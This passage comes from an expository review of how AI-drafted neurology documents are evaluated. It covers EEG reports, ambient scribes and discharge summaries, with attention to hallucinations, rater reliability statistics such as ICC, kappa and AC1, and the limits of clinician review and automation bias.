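| Explanation fully correct | 56.8% | 29.6% |
| Explanation incorrect | 4.9% | 27.2% |
| Contains an error of medical knowledge | 17.3% | 43.2% |
| Contains an error of reasoning | 21.0% | 38.3% |
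| Average accuracy of citations | 76.5% | 19.1% |

Both models correctly chose the frontal lobe for violent, flinging movements of the right arm. Mixtral then placed the source in the right frontal lobe, the wrong hemisphere, and cited incorrect evidence. This did not lower its prediction score, because the seven possible answers did not include a side. Dani and colleagues conclude that correct predictions can be based on invented knowledge and inaccurate citations.

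These models date from 2023, so current ones probably cite sources more accurately, but the scoring problem does not depend on the model. A hospital that tests only whether a draft names the correct lobe will miss both the wrong hemisphere and the invented evidence, either of which could mislead a surgeon.

### Old drugs, old weights and new seizures

Patients with epilepsy often see a neurologist for years, during which their drugs, doses and seizures change. Suppose the 34-year-old woman's neurologist replaces her levetiracetam with lamotrigine. Several old notes would still list levetiracetam, and only the latest would list lamotrigine. A system that summarizes the whole record could write that she takes both, and a claim checker that ignored dates would find support for each drug.

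*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in a language model that read clinic notes about Ugandan children. The model was asked to suggest three possible drug regimens rather than write a note. Two pediatric neurologists each reviewed the same 60 visits by 20 patients, including the notes, the physician's prescription and the model's reasoning.

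Three of the recurring failures would also matter in a generated note:

- The model treated drugs that a child had taken in the past as current, or missed a change between visits.
- It confused focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain, with generalized ones, which involve both sides from the start.
- It carried forward an outdated age or weight.

The second failure arose partly because the model took descriptions at face value. One neurologist objected that it kept treating whole-body convulsions as a reason to choose a drug that treats many seizure types, although the child's EEG showed focal epilepsy. A focal seizure can spread and become a convulsion, so a convulsion alone does not establish the seizure type.

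An outdated weight can make a low dose look adequate. A dose of 450 mg a day is 30 mg/kg a day for a child who weighs 15 kg, but only 22.5 mg/kg a day once the child weighs 20 kg. A note that gives the old weight under a new date would hide this drop, and the doctor might conclude that the drug had failed when the child had outgrown the dose.

The neurologists accepted the model's suggestions in 104 of 120 judgments (87%), even though the researchers had picked 13 of the 20 patients because the model had failed to match the physician's regimen. The neurologists therefore often did not consider it an error when the model disagreed with the prescribing physician. But they found gaps in the reasoning behind suggestions they considered plausible, so a reviewer who checks only the final drug could miss an outdated medication list. The audit does not show how common each error is, because Rajesh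 and colleagues do not count the individual failures and the sample deliberately included many mismatches.

The larger experiment shows how an average can hide errors about medication changes. The drugs stayed the same at 85% of the second and third visits in one group of patients and at 77% in the other. The table shows how often one of the model's three suggestions exactly matched the physician's regimen at these visits.

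| | All second and third visits | Visits at which the drugs changed |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 76.2% | 33.9% |
| Second group | 73.2% | 46.4% |

Predicting a new prescription is harder than recording one the doctor has already made, so a scribe should do better than this, but evaluating it poses the same problem. A scribe that always copied the previous drug list would be right at 85% of these visits in the first group but wrong whenever treatment changed. Evaluators should score the visits with treatment changes separately and include changes of dose, which this experiment did not count.

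Similar errors occur outside neurology. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* reports an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary in 25 German-language summaries. A third of the summaries gave the wrong age, although the model had the dates of birth and discharge. The researchers suggest calculating the age with a conventional program and giving the model the result. Weight can't be calculated this way, so a program can only retrieve the latest measurement and show its date.

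Speech recognition also adds errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor would probably notice either error. A plausible substitution, such as the antifungal Lamisil for Lamictal (a brand of lamotrigine), would be harder to spot. Checking the note against the patient's prescriptions would catch it, unless the doctor had just started the drug.

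### More certainty than the source allows

A draft can also state a guess as fact. This is a particular risk with functional seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but do not come from abnormal electrical discharges in the brain. Wunsch and Hier describe a test of GPT-4 on 41 patients' own accounts of their symptoms, 16 from people with epilepsy and 25 from people with functional seizures. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 57%, which rose to 64% after it saw one worked example. Three experienced neurologists averaged 71%, so even they often could not make the right diagnosis from the accounts alone.

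If a neurologist says "spells" and a scribe writes "epileptic seizures", the note records a diagnosis that the conversation may not establish. The patient could receive unnecessary medication or lose the right to drive. A later doctor may also see no reason to reconsider the diagnosis, because the record presents it as settled.

The thrombectomy summaries contain the same error with numbers. The findings did not always state how many times the specialist had passed the catheter through the artery, so the models sometimes had to infer it. Gemma-2-9b gave a number in 56 summaries and was correct in 23. Mistral-7b-instruct gave one in 38 and was correct in 29. Mistral-7b-instruct was more useful because it made 9 errors, compared with 33 for Gemma-2-9b, although an evaluation based on completeness alone would have ranked Gemma-2-9b higher.

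The findings in 17 of the 100 test reports did not include the score for restored blood flow. In a printed example of such a report, the models still supplied scores, which differed. A safer system would write "not recorded" or mark the score as an inference, so that the specialist could add it from the images.

Eminovic and colleagues suggest giving each statement a confidence score and flagging those below a set level. Rajesh and colleagues tested a similar idea on drug choices by combining a system's suggestions from several versions of its instructions. In their second group of patients, the system's first choice matched the physician's regimen in 75% of all cases and in 95% of the half it was most confident about. The researchers chose the confidence cutoffs after the fact, so a clinic would have to test them on new patients.

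### Letters, discharge summaries and clinic notes

There is much less evidence about ordinary neurology notes. Only two of the roughly 30 core papers in Wunsch and Hier's review are about documentation. One is an opinion piece, and the other is a pilot of an ambient scribe in which 10 of 13 neurology providers reported that they worked more efficiently. This is encouraging about workload, but reported efficiency doesn't measure whether a note is accurate, such as whether it lists the right drug.

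Rattananan (2025), in *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters*, studied letters from family doctors to neurologists. ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, wrote ten letters for each of five scripted scenarios: headache, memory problems, stroke, tremor and a compressed nerve root. One doctor, qualified in both neurology and family medicine, scored all 50. Writing ten letters from the same facts is a good way to find details that a model includes only sometimes. Scripted cases are a weaker test for errors of time because they are unlikely to contain years of outdated notes.

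The larger comparisons of discharge summaries mix specialties. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs from several departments of a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Blinded clinicians scored the two kinds of summary similarly for correctness, with a median of 5 out of 5 for both, and scored the generated ones slightly lower for completeness. They rejected nine of the generated summaries (3.1%) as untrustworthy. A hospital could not tell from these figures how the tool would perform on its stroke ward, because the median could still be 5 if a few summaries named the wrong side.

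Summaries of emergency visits contain two further errors that matter to neurologists. Williams and colleagues counted 11 cases in which GPT-4 invented details of outpatient follow-up, including a neurology appointment absent from the original note. A patient's family doctor might then assume that a specialist was already investigating the symptoms. The other error is the false positive eye-movement test described earlier. In a patient with vertigo, that test helps distinguish a stroke from an inner ear disorder.

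Neurology departments could fill much of this gap by counting a few types of error in their own drafts. None of the studies in this section followed patients to find out what harm the errors caused, so the consequences in the table are clinical inferences.

| Error | Likely consequence | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal EEG called normal | The doctor stops looking for epilepsy or a lesion | Flag drafts whose description and impression conflict |
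| Discharge missed or invented | Treatment comes late, or the patient takes drugs for no reason | Have experts review the waveform, and count misses and false alarms separately |
| Wrong side or artery | Doctors scan or treat the wrong place | Compare the side of the symptom and the side of the lesion separately with the source |
| Complication left out | Staff give an unsafe drug or fail to monitor the patient | Search the procedure report for complications and require a statement about them |
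| Old drug listed as current | The patient restarts a drug or takes two instead of one | Compare with the latest dated prescription and ask the patient |
| Old age or weight | A child's dose is too low or too high | Calculate age from the date of birth, and show when staff measured the weight |
| Focal and generalized seizures confused | The doctor chooses an unsuitable drug or overlooks surgery | Compare with the EEG and the neurologist's own classification |
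| Seizure count without a period | The doctor misjudges whether treatment works | Require start and end dates for every count |
| Possible diagnosis written as definite | The patient receives needless treatment or has to stop driving | Treat certainty as part of the claim |
| Invented follow-up | Nobody arranges the appointment | Compare with the booking system |
| Invented evidence for a correct answer | The doctor trusts a conclusion more than it deserves | Open the cited source and check what it supports |

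## Studies in which clinicians rate generated reports

Researchers ask clinicians to rate drafts because some questions, such as whether the impression gives a finding the right weight, need a clinician's judgment. The meaning of an average rating of 4 out of 5 depends on who the raters were, what they could check the drafts against and how closely they agreed.

### Six experts, 20 cases and no EEG

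To evaluate CELM, Pradeepkumar and colleagues drew 20 cases at random from the test sets of both hospitals. For each case, six experts read the clinician's report beside three unlabeled drafts. One draft came from CELM and the other two from versions of Qwen3-4B, one given a list of signal power values and the other connected to the EEG network through a single linear layer. The experts rated every draft from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: clinical correctness, coverage of the findings, accuracy of details such as side and frequency, readiness for real-world use, and completeness. They then ranked the three drafts.

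| Design choice | What CELM's developers did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Recruited clinicians and biomedical engineers from their own networks | The raters may favor the project, and some may not read EEGs for a living |
| Material | Showed the reference report and the drafts, but not the EEG | The ratings measure agreement with the reference, not truth |
| Blinding | Hid the names of the systems | Writing style can still give a system away |
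| Scale | Used five-point ratings and a ranking | One dangerous error may cost only a point or two |
| Number of cases | Had all six experts rate the same 20 | Rare findings and rare errors may not appear at all |
| Disagreements | Kept the separate ratings, with no consensus step | An expert who alone notices an error has little effect on the average |

CELM scored significantly higher than both competitors on all five dimensions. It came first in 98 of 120 rankings (82%), with an average rank of 1.29. If every expert ranked all three drafts, these figures imply that CELM came last more often (13 times) than second (9 times). Thirteen rankings are too few to show why, but the developers could check whether CELM had called an abnormal recording normal in those cases, which is a known failure.

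The developers describe the experts as research collaborators and peers who volunteered without pay. They do not say how many were clinicians. An engineer can check whether two reports list the same findings but is less able to judge whether a report is ready for clinical use.

Hiding the names may not have fully prevented favoritism. In the published examples, CELM's drafts use the same stock phrases as the Brigham reports, while the drafts written from signal power give values in decibels. The experts had the reference in front of them, so they could probably see which draft resembled it most. Some of CELM's lead may therefore come from matching the hospital's house style.

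The study would have been more useful with a fourth draft, written by CELM from another patient's recording. Both CELM drafts would have had the same style, so any preference for the correct patient's draft would have come from its content. A second neurologist's report on the same recording would have shown how high a competent human scores. Without either comparison, the study shows that CELM's drafts are better than two weak alternatives, but not that they are good enough to use.

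Without the EEG, the experts could not tell when the clinician's report was wrong, which matters most for the rating of clinical correctness. Researchers could avoid this by having experts judge each draft against the recording before showing them the clinician's report.

### What a reliability of 0.79 describes

Pradeepkumar and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, ICC(2,k), of 0.79. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in a panel's average ratings comes from real differences between the reports:

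ICC(2,k) = R / (R + E/k)

R is the variance between reports, E is the variance that the raters add through differing strictness and inconsistency, and k is the number of raters. A larger panel makes E/k smaller, so the average becomes more reliable even if no individual rater improves. Rearranging the formula gives the reliability of one rater:

ICC for one rater = ICC(2,k) / (k − (k − 1) × ICC(2,k))

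All six experts rated every case, so k is 6 and the result is 0.79 / (6 − 5 × 0.79), or about 0.39. The developers class 0.79 as good, following a guideline that calls values below 0.5 poor. The 0.79 is correct for the average of six experts' ratings, but a hospital that asked one neurologist to rate drafts on the same scale should expect a value closer to 0.39.

The other published statistics fit this lower figure. Ratings by different experts were within one point of each other 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the dimension, compared with the 52% expected if two people chose numbers from 1 to 5 at random. The remaining ratings differed by two points or more, as when one expert calls a draft good and another calls it poor. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters order the reports on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.40 and 0.49. For six raters, this corresponds to an average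 correlation of only about 0.28 to 0.39 between two experts' orderings.

Even the panel's reliability of 0.79 may be a poor measure of how well the experts could distinguish among CELM's own drafts, because two-thirds of the rated reports came from its competitors. Suppose every CELM draft deserved a 4 and every competing draft a 2.3, and each rating differed from that score by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The reliability would then be 0.39 for one rater and 0.79 for six, as in the study, even though the experts could not tell a good CELM draft from a bad one. Calculating the ICC for CELM's 20 drafts alone would show whether the experts could tell them apart.

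Averaging experts' ratings is a reasonable way to compare systems but a poor way to find errors. If five experts give a draft report 5 for correctness and a sixth gives it 1 after noticing that it places the sharp waves on the wrong side, the average is still 4.3. A majority vote would also overrule the sixth expert. Researchers would do better to send the disputed statement back to the whole panel with the relevant stretch of EEG.

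### 292 pairs of discharge summaries

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Dutch hospital study mentioned earlier, is the largest blinded comparison here. Clinicians rated the physician's summary alongside GPT-4o's rather than using it as the reference standard. Two of eight clinicians (four junior, four senior) rated each of the 292 pairs without knowing which summary GPT-4o had written. They received written instructions but no joint training.

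GPT-4o's and the physicians' summaries both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. GPT-4o's summaries scored lower for completeness (4.5, compared with 5) but higher for conciseness (5, compared with 4.5). They averaged 124 words, while the physicians' averaged 204. Adding the scores together lets brevity offset missing information, which is a problem if the management plan is missing. Twenty of GPT-4o's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and nine of those lacked a management plan.

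The researchers also asked, "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?" At least one reviewer answered no for 43 of GPT-4o's summaries (14.7%) and 13 of the physicians' (4.5%), a roughly threefold difference that the total score did not show.

Some of the distrust may have been a reaction to style. GPT-4o's summaries ranged from 68 to 176 words and the physicians' from 40 to 966, so an attentive reviewer could often have guessed the source. In an earlier study by the same group, clinicians usually identified the generated summaries correctly but trusted both kinds about equally.

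The reviewers did not have access to the patients' full records, but the researchers point out that family doctors often read discharge summaries without them too. This makes the ratings a realistic measure of how a summary comes across, but a weaker test of its accuracy. The reviewers identified no hallucinations in GPT-4o's summaries, but they had no separate score for them and could only have noticed invented content that was implausible or conflicted with the other summary. For example, a wrong dose of levetiracetam would look fine if it was an ordinary one.

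Neurology supplied 28 of the pairs. GPT-4o's neurology summaries had a median total of 14, like most departments, but their scores ranged from 9 to 15, and 9 was the lowest value listed for any department. Their correctness scores ranged from 2 to 5. (The paper labels these as interquartile ranges, but they are too wide to fit the hospital-wide results and are probably the lowest and highest scores.)

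### Why kappa and AC1 disagree about the same ratings

The trust ratings also show how much a reliability figure depends on the choice of statistic. The table gives the reviewers' answers for GPT-4o's summaries. The reviewers disagreed on 34 of them, and the table is based on the assumption that each reviewer was the one who doubted the summary in 17 of those cases.

| | Reviewer B trusts it | Reviewer B does not | Total |
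|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A trusts it | 249 | 17 | 266 |
| Reviewer A does not | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Total | 266 | 26 | 292 |

The reviewers agreed on 258 of 292 summaries, or 88.4%. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct this figure for chance with the formula given earlier, but estimate chance agreement differently. For kappa, it is the agreement expected if each reviewer gave verdicts at random in the same proportions as their actual verdicts. Both reviewers said yes 91.1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.911² + 0.089², or 0.838. For AC1, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of one verdict. With p = 0.089, the expected agreement is 0.162.

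kappa = (0.884 − 0.838) / (1 − 0.838) = 0.28

AC1 = (0.884 − 0.162) / (1 − 0.162) = 0.86

The gap is even wider for the physicians' summaries. The reviewers agreed on 95.5% of them, which gives an AC1 of 0.95 but a kappa of about −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Kappa is so low because the two reviewers never distrusted the same summary, although one or the other distrusted 13 of them.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 partly because it avoids the paradox. But kappa's low value is informative when the goal is to find errors. AC1 is high because the reviewers agreed about the many summaries neither doubted. When one reviewer rejected a GPT-4o summary, the other also rejected it only 35% of the time (18 of 52 rejections). Studies of rare errors should report that percentage, or the whole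 table, along with either coefficient.

The usual verbal labels make the confusion worse, because the same ratings can get different labels under kappa and AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, conventionally "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, conventionally "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying kappa's labels to AC1 for this reason. The same caution applies to the clinicians' AC1 of 0.88 in the VeriFact study and to the Dutch study's figure of 0.93 for the correctness of GPT-4o's summaries, which uses AC2, a version for ordered scales. Most of the correctness scores in the Dutch study were at or near 5, so the reviewers had few opportunities to disagree.

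### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose experts check 30 generated reports and find no hallucinations. As with the 25 CREOLA notes that contained no major omissions, the true rate could still be well above zero. If a share *p* of all reports contains a hallucination, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reports contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the conventional upper limit:

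p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Reports checked, with no hallucination found | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 292 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even if experts check 30 reports and find no invented content, the system could still produce it in nearly one report in ten. To rule out a rate above 1%, they would have to check 299 reports and find none.

These limits assume that reviewers notice every hallucination. If they notice only a fraction, we have to divide the limit by that fraction. The Dutch reviewers found no hallucinations in 292 summaries, which gives an apparent limit of 1.0%. If reviewers without the record recognize only one hallucination in five, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Giving them the record could improve the evidence more than adding several hundred summaries.

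Having more people rate the same reports does not enlarge the sample in this sense. CELM's six experts produced 360 ratings on each dimension, but they saw only 20 of its drafts. If one recording in ten contains epileptiform discharges, a random set of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none, and the experts would learn nothing about whether CELM can find them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a comparison of a commercial scribe with expert-written notes, gives its sample size as 388 notes, but it covers 194 notes from 97 visits, with each note rated by two people.

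### The PDQI-9 and what it leaves out

Studies of AI scribes often use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). A rater scores a note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on nine qualities: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. "Synthesized" means the note reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and the ability to plan care. According to *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, earlier work validated the instrument for progress notes and discharge summaries.

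Researchers often change the list of items. Several drop "up-to-date" because their raters see a single visit. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* dropped it because the researchers did not have the patients' other recent notes. Studies of AI scribes commonly add freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias, which brings the maximum score to 50. A total of 37 is therefore excellent on an eight-item version but mediocre on a ten-item one. In neurology, dropping "up-to-date" also removes the item most likely to lose points when a note lists a discontinued drug as current.

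Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration used the ten-item version for the broadest comparison of scribes. They recorded five standardized primary-care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, write notes from the audio (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty blinded raters scored the notes, with six assigned to each case.

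The human notes scored higher in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives the averages for three of them:

| Invented case | Human notes (of 50) | AI notes (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure follow-up | 38.4 | 32.8 |

The clinicians' notes scored highest in the noisy case, where the AI scribes did worst, so people could clearly understand the recording. But only one case had background noise, so the study cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the case itself. Averaging the scores of 11 products also hides whether most did poorly or a few produced almost nothing. Federal Practitioner reports that contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting results for individual vendors, so a hospital cannot use the study to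 choose a scribe.

With invented visits, the researchers know exactly what was said and every scribe receives the same recording. But the visits are less realistic because the clinicians were not working in a busy clinic and had only the audio, without their usual knowledge of the patient. The five visits, none of them in neurology, also cover a tiny part of medicine, no matter how many people write and rate notes about them.

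Across all the cases, the scribes' largest deficits were in thoroughness (1.23 points), organization (1.06) and usefulness (1.03), according to HealthDay (2026). Organization and usefulness concern how well the note serves its reader, not whether its statements are true.

A smaller Australian comparison reached the opposite result. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient clinics on the Gold Coast. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. One senior clinician from the project team scored all the notes, so the result depends on that person's standards. The clinician could check the notes' claims about the conversation against a transcript of each visit.

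The total is misleading because it hides the scribe's slightly lower score for accuracy (4.67, compared with 4.83). Its notes scored higher on the other seven items, with the largest difference on organization. They averaged 4.83 for freedom from hallucination, which suggests that invented content was rare. But 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey reported seeing hallucinations, including medications, drug allergies and blood pressures that nobody had discussed.

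These findings can both be right. Clinicians in the trial used the scribe for an average of 75 consultations each. If the survey respondents used it as often, 47% of them would see at least one hallucination even if fewer than 1% of notes contained a noticeable one. At that rate, 18 notes would usually contain none. The rate probably varied between clinicians, since a fifth of those who reported hallucinations described them as frequent.

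The PDQI-9 gives little weight to a single dangerous error. Suppose a scribe writes a note for the 34-year-old woman in the invented example that is perfect except that it places her sharp waves on the right. A rater who notices the error might give the note 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, for a total of 46 out of 50. That is higher than the average score for human notes in any of the three Veterans cases above. A rater who sees only the note would have no reason to deduct points.

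Including an item on hallucination doesn't solve this, because clinicians rate the degree of hallucination rather than count the errors. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* reports an average of 4.0 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination in simulated neurology visits. That score could mean that most notes contained a trivial invention, or that a few contained serious ones. Neurology had the highest total score of the four specialties, at about 41 out of 50, though the differences were not statistically significant.

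The PDQI-9 is still useful for measuring note quality, because a note can be correct but impossible to follow, and a list of false claims would not show that. To assess both readability and accuracy, evaluators need the scale and a separate count of errors that records their severity.

### Recognizing a machine's writing

Blinded studies assume that raters cannot tell which texts a machine wrote, and researchers can test this by asking raters to identify them. In *The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026), nine experts classified 100 medical reports in English and French, half written by people and half by Phi-4, a small open model. The experts were right 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. A program trained on such texts was right 98% of the time.

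In a separate task, the experts rated the generated reports about 4.6 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness. A quarter of the reports in that task were human-written controls. Four of the nine experts were certified physicians. The paper describes the other five as residents in one place and medical students in another. The difference matters because a student may miss errors that a specialist would catch.

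The source material is a bigger problem for the accuracy scores. The team had no patient records, so a language model extracted structured data from published case reports and sample transcripts, and Phi-4 wrote new reports from those data. The experts compared the new reports with the extracted data. If the extraction had omitted the word "left" from a description of a seizure, the new report could have omitted it too and still received full marks for completeness.

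Rouhizadeh and colleagues conclude that human oversight alone is no longer a reliable safeguard against AI errors. Their experiment does not test this, because recognizing who wrote a report is a different skill from finding its mistakes. A neurologist who cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote "right temporal sharp waves" can still open the recording and see that the sharp waves are on the left. The program that identified authorship correctly 98% of the time relied on vocabulary and other features of style, so it would classify a flawless generated report and a dangerous one the same way.

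The 60% result is encouraging for researchers planning a blinded comparison, because raters' knowledge of the source could have done little to bias their ratings. It may not hold for other documents. Rouhizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the human texts in this study were unusually polished, and the two neurologists who read synthetic epilepsy letters from King's College Hospital identified most of them as synthetic. Each study should therefore ask its own raters to guess the source after scoring.

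Measuring whether experts catch errors requires drafts with known errors. A team could take 100 accurate EEG drafts, change the side of a finding in 20, delete an abnormality in another 20, and give all 100 to neurologists along with the recordings. The share of planted errors the neurologists found would directly estimate their detection rate. That rate is needed to calculate upper limits, and none of the rating studies above provides it.

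## Review by the clinician who signs the report

Developers often respond to concerns about errors by pointing out that a clinician reviews every draft before signing it. This assumes that the clinician has the evidence needed to check the draft, looks at it, notices the error and corrects it. An error reaches the record if any of these steps fails:

share of errors corrected = evidence available × evidence examined × error noticed × error corrected

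Each term is the share of errors that pass that step toward correction, out of those that passed the earlier steps. If every term were 90%, clinicians would correct 66% of errors and leave the other 34% in the signed reports.

### A pilot with 31 physicians

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinic pilot mentioned earlier, in which 31 physicians at University of California, Davis Health used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Most worked in family practice or internal medicine, and none was a neurologist. The physicians rated 356 of their own drafts (4.7%) for omissions, hallucinations, accidental inclusions (things said at the visit that the scribe misreported or attributed to the wrong person) and bias (content that might lead to unfair treatment of some patients). They also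 rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Problem | Drafts affected | Drafts with a rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of the drafts had no significant errors, but they count only errors rated 4 or 5 as significant. Errors rated 3 included a false statement that the patient was taking methadone and an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, which contradicted the treatment plan. If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained a significant error, or 13 per physician in two months.

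The true rate of serious errors could well be higher. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. They judged the drafts from their own knowledge of the visit, usually a few hours later, although a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours afterward. The count excludes errors that the physicians overlooked, so 94.7% is the share of drafts in which the physician noticed nothing serious.

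### What unedited notes reveal

The scribe's vendor measured editing by dividing the number of word-level changes by the number of words in the finished note. Because of technical problems, only 960 of the 7,545 notes had individual figures. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The physicians may have carefully read many of the notes they left unedited, since they found no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated. They left far fewer than 68% unedited, which suggests that much of the editing concerned style or extra detail. Editing a note also does not prove that the physician checked all of it. Someone could rewrite the plan and leave a false drug allergy above it. An important correction can be very small, since changing "right" to "left" in a 300-word note alters only 0.3% of the words.

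If the 143 unedited notes contained serious errors as often as the rated drafts did, about eight of them entered the record with a serious error. The number could be close to zero if physicians left a draft alone only after finding it correct. Taylor and colleagues do not report whether the errors that physicians rated remained in the signed notes. Comparing the 19 drafts that had serious errors with their signed versions would show whether those errors were corrected.

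The team suggests monitoring the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time. If a physician changes 10% of the words at first and 1% six months later, either the scribe has improved or the physician has stopped reading closely. Checking a few notes against the recorded visits could show which.

A clinician who notices an error may not correct it everywhere in the report. For example, a neurologist could correct the side of the sharp waves in the EEG description but miss the same mistake in the impression, which is the part the referring doctor is most likely to read.

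### How many errors reviewers notice

May and colleagues tested reviewers by planting errors in simulated oncology discharge summaries, according to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026). The errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and conflicting laboratory values. Oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of the planted errors.

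Radiologists did better in an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, described in the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. The researchers planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents found 80.0%. The oncology summaries were described as complex, which may explain part of the difference. If the physicians in the California pilot noticed serious errors only as often as the oncologists did, about 11% of drafts would actually contain one. This is only a rough indication because the tasks differ so much.

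Omissions are harder to notice than inventions. Sorin and Klang (2026) make the same point about the limits of clinician review in *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter about errors that persist after signing. A sentence such as "The patient has diabetes" prompts the physician to ask whether it is true, but to notice an omission, the physician has to remember the missing fact or look for it in the source.

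Language models seem especially prone to omissions. In a study of records for poisoned patients, Zhu, Pan and colleagues found an average of 1.45 omissions per record for GPT-5.1, 1.62 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.68 for physicians. Omissions accounted for about four-fifths of the models' extra errors compared with physicians.

Patients sometimes catch errors that the clinician missed. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who found a fabricated claim of drug use in a medical letter. She could recognize the error because it was about her own life, but a patient reading an EEG report would have no such way of knowing that a sharp wave was invented.

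### Why an EEG draft is a special case

A physician who reviews a scribe's note took part in the visit and can check the draft against memory, whereas a neurologist who opens a drafted EEG report may not have seen the recording yet. The neurologist can consult the recording, but checking the draft fully means reading the EEG as if there were no draft.

In the invented example, the 34-year-old woman's 30-minute recording fills 180 ten-second pages. If the draft gives a time for each of her five sharp waves, the neurologist can check them on five pages, which takes 15 seconds at three seconds a page. To confirm that she had no seizures, or that the draft has not left out any slowing, the neurologist must read all 180 pages, which takes nine minutes. The draft still saves the neurologist from writing the report, but it saves reading time only if the neurologist skips pages, and the neurologist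 will not catch any abnormality that the system missed on those pages.

Checking generated text thoroughly is slow. Clinicians in the VeriFact study needed about two and a half minutes per statement, and at that rate a summary with 30 statements would take more than an hour. Busy clinicians are likely to check only some statements, and the draft influences which ones they check.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence contradicts it. In EEG reading, a neurologist might accept a doubtful waveform as a discharge because the AI draft lists it, or look less carefully because the draft reports none. This can easily happen with borderline waveforms, since experts often disagree about them even without a draft.

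None of the EEG or radiology studies cited here gave clinicians a mixture of correct and incorrect AI drafts and then counted the errors in the reports they signed. Such an experiment would also need a group that read the same recordings without drafts, so that the researchers could tell whether a draft had caused a mistake or the neurologist would have made it anyway.

The comparison's results could look good on average and still reveal strong automation bias. The figures in this table are invented, and all the recordings contain discharges.

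| What the neurologist receives | Share of recordings | Discharges missed by the neurologist |
|---|---|---|
| No draft (comparison group) | 100% | 20% |
| Draft that reports the discharges | 85% | 5% |
| Draft that omits the discharges | 15% | 60% |

With drafts, neurologists would miss the discharges in 13% of recordings (0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 60%), compared with 20% without drafts. The drafts would therefore help overall, but when a draft omitted the discharges, neurologists would miss them three times as often as they would without a draft. If the system omitted discharges in more than about 27% of these recordings, neurologists would do worse with drafts than without.

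One safeguard is for the neurologist to read the recording and note the main findings before opening the draft. The neurologist still saves time on writing the report, though not on reading the recording. Disagreements between the notes and the draft can also show what to recheck. If the draft mentions a right temporal sharp wave that the neurologist did not note, the neurologist can go back and check the recording for it.

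### Language models as second reviewers

A second language model could check the draft before or after the clinician does. In the oncology study, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the planted errors and GPT o4-mini-high found 87.8%, both far more than the specialists found. Gemma 3 27B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, found only 35.6%. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside company should therefore test the model it would use.

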